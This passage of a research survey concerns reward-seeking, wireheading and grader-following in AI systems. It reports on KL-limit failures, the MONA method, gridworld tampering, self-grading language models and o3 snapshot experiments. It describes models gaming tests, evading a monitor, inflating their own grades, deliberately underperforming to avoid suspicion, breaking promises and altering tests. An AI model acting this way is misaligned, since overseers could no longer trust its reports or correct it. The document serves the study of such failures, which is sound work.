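Developers of language models often limit reward-seeking more directly. They train a base model to predict what people write, then train it further for reward while penalising departures from the base model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much evidence an observer would expect to get from the agent's actions that the agent, rather than the base model, chose them. Quantilisation is a related method.

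*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail if the base model is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people. Suppose a trusted person would never press a certain button, but the imitator hasn't seen enough to be sure of this and gives pressing it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator, pressing the button 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

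More careful reasoning would not lead the imitator to rule the act out, because a good Bayesian should be uncertain about what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation. The agent can then seek out whichever of the possibilities the imitator hasn't ruled out brings the most reward.

Solomonoff's prior gives the most weight to simple behaviour. For every model of the person, it also contains a variant that acts identically until some unprecedented event and then switches to a plan with nearly maximal reward. The variant adds only a description of the event, a rule for adding up rewards, a search procedure and a target value for the search, not a list of the plan's actions.

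If these additions take $\Delta$ bits, the variant has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original model. Data from before the event can't change this ratio, because the two models have made the same predictions. The agent can wait for the event and then carry out the plan with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits.

For example, if $\Delta$ is 20, the imitator assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to the person switching. An agent that makes this switch adds at most 20 bits of divergence, or about 14 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It adds this divergence only once, however long it then follows the plan, so the average per step over a million steps is negligible.

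Like $\mu_E$, the variants agree with the truth until something new happens. The pessimistic agent avoids new events because of $\mu_E$. An agent that only has to stay close to the imitator can instead use the variants to behave differently after a new event and still meet that requirement.

More training data hardly helps. It affects the bound only because the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe as more events acquire precedents. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Total variation distance, another common measure, does worse. Even with a perfect imitation of the person, an agent that maximises reward under that limit increases the probability only of actions that maximise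 reward.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. Another model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. Mixtral was also the base model, and a KL budget limited the agent's total divergence from it to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

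The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so mutual silence brought a steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent could make the silence reliable, and it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it was only moderately successful. Both agents used much of their budget early in the conversation, and continuing the pattern then required very little more.

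GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one from the less optimised model.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

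A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that has a 1 in 22,000 probability under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps silent in even that share of real conversations. Lengthening the conversation without raising the total budget did not make silence less frequent, and silence was more frequent with a budget of 20 nats. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

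The experiment shows that an agent can easily redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour that its demonstrators would rarely show. It doesn't test whether plans with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, and no agent in it tampered with its reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and the training were too weak for the full failure to appear.

One proposal is to replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2022. The pessimistic imitator uses several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it.

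| | Work | Rest | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the person | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second model of the person | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

The imitator's action probabilities add up to only 0.8, and it asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model of the person is among those it considers, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent whose divergence from the imitator is within some limit is therefore also within that limit of the person. In this example, an agent with any finite limit on divergence would never press the button.

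The chance that the agent asks for help falls to zero over time, but until then it may sometimes be unable to act without a person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a first step. They hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could leave out the model that matters.

### One step at a time, with approval

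Researchers have tested a close relative of BoMAI's short horizon on trained systems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon to a single step and let an overseer supply the foresight. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action on

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can take as long as necessary over this estimate but must not base it on what the action actually led to.

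Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, so it gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. It still has an incentive to make its present action look better to the overseer than it is.

The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third is a small grid.

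| Task | What ordinary training taught | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests so simple that almost any program passes | Write tests that represent the problem well |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide on it | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary to get past a monitor | Leave nationality out of the summary and the decision |
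| Push a block into a hole under a camera | Block the camera and score twice | Score once |

MONA prevented the undesired strategy in all three settings, without any extra ability to detect it. In the programming task, ordinary training led to a higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. MONA could work well even when the overseer's estimates were noisy. But when the estimates depended on actual outcomes, such strategies could return, even though the agent still optimised one step at a time.

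The language-model tasks had only two steps each, so the evidence about longer plans comes from the grid. MONA also doesn't prevent single actions that earn undeserved reward, such as telling users what they want to hear. Since the agent learns only plans whose value the overseer can foresee, it misses good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer could not have approved that move in advance for the right reasons. Partly because of this limitation, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and presented it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

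## Do trained systems behave as the theory predicts?

AIXI and BoMAI maximise reward by definition. Training a neural network uses reward to adjust its weights, but the finished network may or may not pursue reward. The theory therefore describes trained systems only if optimal reward-maximisers wirehead when they can and training with reward produces reward-maximisers. The arguments so far have supported only the first claim.

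### Reward as a goal or as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, accepts that AIXI would wirehead, but doesn't think any real training method approaches AIXI in the limit. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers the reward to the completed task when it can have only one of them. He doesn't expect training to produce such an agent by default.

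His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, and those computations were about rubbish. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. It has never acted to get the button pressed, so it has no reason to press it. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and it would then collect less rubbish.

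In a later note, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without a model of the world. A simple case shows why the method matters. If an agent tampers with probability $p$ and otherwise works, the expected change in its log-odds of tampering after one update is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{tamper}} - r_{\text{work}})$$

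The factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's probability of tampering at each step, is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but only about a millionth when $p$ is one in a million. An agent with the smaller $p$ would have a 0.05% chance of tampering at least once in 500 steps. AIXI does not have to tamper by chance first, because it can predict the reward for an act it has never tried.

Training favours policies that get high reward, but Turner points out that it equally favours anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, the agent may learn to seek red objects. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing people who care mainly about spreading their genes. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm finds the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume thorough exploration, which would kill most agents in the real world.

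In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should select the first policy. Lukas Finnveden adds that this doesn't require large errors in the reward. If people rate the answers, a system can almost always do slightly better by predicting which answer they will rate highest.

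Jacob Cannell objects that an agent which can predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward itself, and would pursue it. Turner answers that people recognised vices as habit-forming long before they knew about reward circuitry in the brain. Steven Byrnes takes a position in between, and would say only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, since one that already likes completing tasks might deliberately avoid experiences that would change that preference.

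Turner concedes that training on many different tasks may strengthen reward-focused thinking, because reward is what the tasks have in common. He also concedes that he hadn't analysed systems that are first trained on large amounts of text and then trained with reward. Modern language models are usually trained in both ways, so his argument is least secure for them.

### Early demonstrations in gridworlds

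Aslanides's 2016 software includes a demonstration of wireheading. An approximation of AIXI searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its sensors so that every later percept carries the largest reward the program allows, about $10^{16}$. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally until this second tile comes within that range, then goes straight to it. After that, every action brings the same reward, and the agent stops doing anything useful.

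This is interference with the reward channel, just as Ring and Orseau argued. But Aslanides programmed the agent to plan for reward, as Everitt and Hutter did with the reward-maximiser in their toy model the same year. The demonstration therefore illustrates the claim about optimal agents and is not evidence about what training produces.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, trained A2C, a policy-gradient method, and Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Neither algorithm had a built-in model of the world. In one grid, the agent's task is to water tomatoes, each of which has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. Its reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. Stepping into a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered without changing any of them.

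After a million training steps, both algorithms earned high reward by using the bucket but scored badly on a hidden measure that counted the tomatoes actually watered. The bucket is a small delusion box because it alters the agent's observations. Both algorithms also did badly in a grid version of the boat race, where they moved back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. The reward was badly specified there, as it was in the original game.

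These agents learned to tamper, but the grids made tampering easy to discover. Each grid was at most ten tiles wide, and Rainbow began by acting entirely at random, so it was likely to find the bucket by accident. Tampering was also easy to discover in REALab, where standard algorithms learned to disturb their feedback. Neither experiment tests whether an agent would seek out a form of tampering it had never tried.

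Another grid tested whether agents take into account changes to their own future behaviour. The agent can collect gold worth 50, and on the way it can drink whisky worth 5, which makes it act at random 90% of the time. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, drank the whisky, while a version that learned with the SARSA rule avoided it. This matches the suggestion by Everitt and colleagues that Q-learning agents may ignore such changes and SARSA agents may account for them.

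### Models that grade their own answers

A language model controls its reward channel completely if its reward is the grade it gives itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examines this case, starting with a condition under which wireheading must yield more reward than doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every state offers a wireheading action whose expected observed reward is 1. Any action that affects the reward only by changing the world yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$.

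Always wireheading is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, without the scaling factor used in the first section. Working for one step and behaving optimally afterwards is worth at most

$$r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

so wireheading is better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. If honest work earns at most 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8. The result holds for every discount factor, including zero, so a short planning horizon wouldn't help. It is simpler than Ring and Orseau's threshold because wireheading never fails.

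The experiments used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. The external score for the summaries was an automatic measure of their overlap with reference summaries. Training lasted 500 rounds under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
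|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used identical prompts, so a difference in their results should come from the model's control of its reward. When Llama summarised articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, which used ordinary training, both were about 0.20.

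Grade inflation is the average self-assigned grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the reward ignored the grade and so gave no incentive either to inflate it or to make it accurate. Control of the reward thus accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation in the Selfgrade condition. On reviews and arithmetic, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative.

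Inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20 for reviews. The study attributes the difference to the ambiguity of summarising, which may make a certain reward more attractive than an uncertain one. But a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly cannot inflate its grades by more than 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks. Lower inflation on an easier task therefore doesn't show that the grades were more honest.

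Llama mostly abandoned its tasks in the Selfgrade condition, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The study suggests that capable models may treat honest work and wireheading as two sources of reward that add up. But a correct answer earned nothing by itself in this condition, so Mistral may simply have kept an ability it already had because training did little to weaken it.

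These results concern control of the measurement itself rather than a loophole in a task. They confirm that ordinary training can lead a model to wirehead when it has an incentive to, though the behavior was easy to discover here. The models didn't have to break into anything, and the inflation in the Honest condition suggests that they readily gave summaries high grades. They were trained with REINFORCE, one of the algorithms Turner names, and his account fits the outcome well, since reward would strengthen a habit of giving high grades whether or not the model cared about reward. The study didn't test whether the models would do something unfamiliar to get more reward.

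### Tampering and loopholes in larger models

Larger language models often work as agents that write and run code, with an automatic program checking the result. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of reward hacking in such settings. A model may exploit flaws in a learned reward, satisfy the visible tests without solving the problem, neglect qualities that nobody measures, or manipulate the environment in which its work is checked. Only the last clearly interferes with the reward channel, while the others exploit a poor specification.

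*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 0.9% for GPT-4o, and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.5. In several models with low rates, the most common exploit was using leaked information, which leaves the reward channel intact. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 also tried to change the constraints of their tasks, which is closer to tampering.

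DeepSeek-V3, a sibling of R1-Zero without its reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of only 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* considers the comparison only suggestive because it covers just one family of models. Exploit rates also depend heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games with planted loopholes and found that how often a model cheated in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another. An AIXI-like reward-maximiser would take any loophole it judged worthwhile, so some of this variation could come from which loopholes the models noticed, but it could equally come from separate habits.

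*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives clearer evidence of habit, in a case where models interfered with the check itself. Two small Qwen models trained on number puzzles with a prompt stating that their checking program had a loophole, and they exploited it almost every time. When the researchers removed that sentence from the prompt after training, the interference almost disappeared. The paper concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and that the models hadn't deeply internalised it. A model whose general aim was reward would have had a reason to remember the loophole.

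*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several reports that suggest newer models behave more deliberately. According to the AI company Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, which evaluates AI systems, recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested in the same way. In both cases the model obtained information about the evaluation but did not overwrite a reward.

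Anthropic also found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. With Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader during training. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation had been helping the model to earn reward. Turner's rubbish robot made its decisions without using such a representation.

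### Does a model follow its grader?

A model whose goal is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose goal is to help its user, as long as the grader rewards helpfulness. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs affect its behavior.

The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Neither set shows an AI system acting on either preference. The conflict between the grader and the leaders matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that everyone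 shared it.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead, which they attribute to weak training.

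They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. Unlike the model OpenAI released, these had received no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots followed the grader's stylistic preferences more strongly on average. The increase was clear on short tasks and mixed on some more complex ones. How the models weighed users, leadership and a fictional European law against each other changed comparatively little, so they hadn't just become more responsive to documents.

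A further experiment examined honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

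A model loyal to the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the early and late snapshots, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. Before it saw any of the documents, the late snapshot broke its promise close to 87% of the time. In a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

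These results are hard to explain as habits tied to particular tasks. The invented documents gave no reward for single quotation marks or broken promises, yet the late snapshot changed its behaviour to suit the grader they described. The simplest explanation is that its training had strengthened a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards. Christiano expected this, and Turner allowed that it might happen with training on a broad range of tasks.

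Following a grader is different from wireheading. The o3 experiments measured whether a model would satisfy the grader's judgement, but gave it no way to replace that judgement with a higher number. The definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that satisfies its grader to serve another aim, such as avoiding further modification. Such a model might stop seeking reward once nobody could modify it, whereas AIXI never would.

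One comparison involves two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained on programming tasks in a way that led them to alter the tests that determined their reward. Højmark and colleagues measured, before and after this training, how far each model's coding style shifted towards the grader's preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

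The documents in this experiment didn't mention altering tests, so learning to tamper seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more attentive to graders in general. The effect on Kimi K2.5 was much weaker, which may be because it learned less from the training, as Redwood's impressions suggest. *Countdown-Code* found a narrower effect in smaller models, but it tested only whether the tampering continued without a prompt, not whether the models had begun to follow graders in other matters.

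Højmark and colleagues caution that their evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short, simple tasks. They also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. A more capable model might notice that someone had implanted these beliefs and suppress the behaviour that would reveal its preferences.
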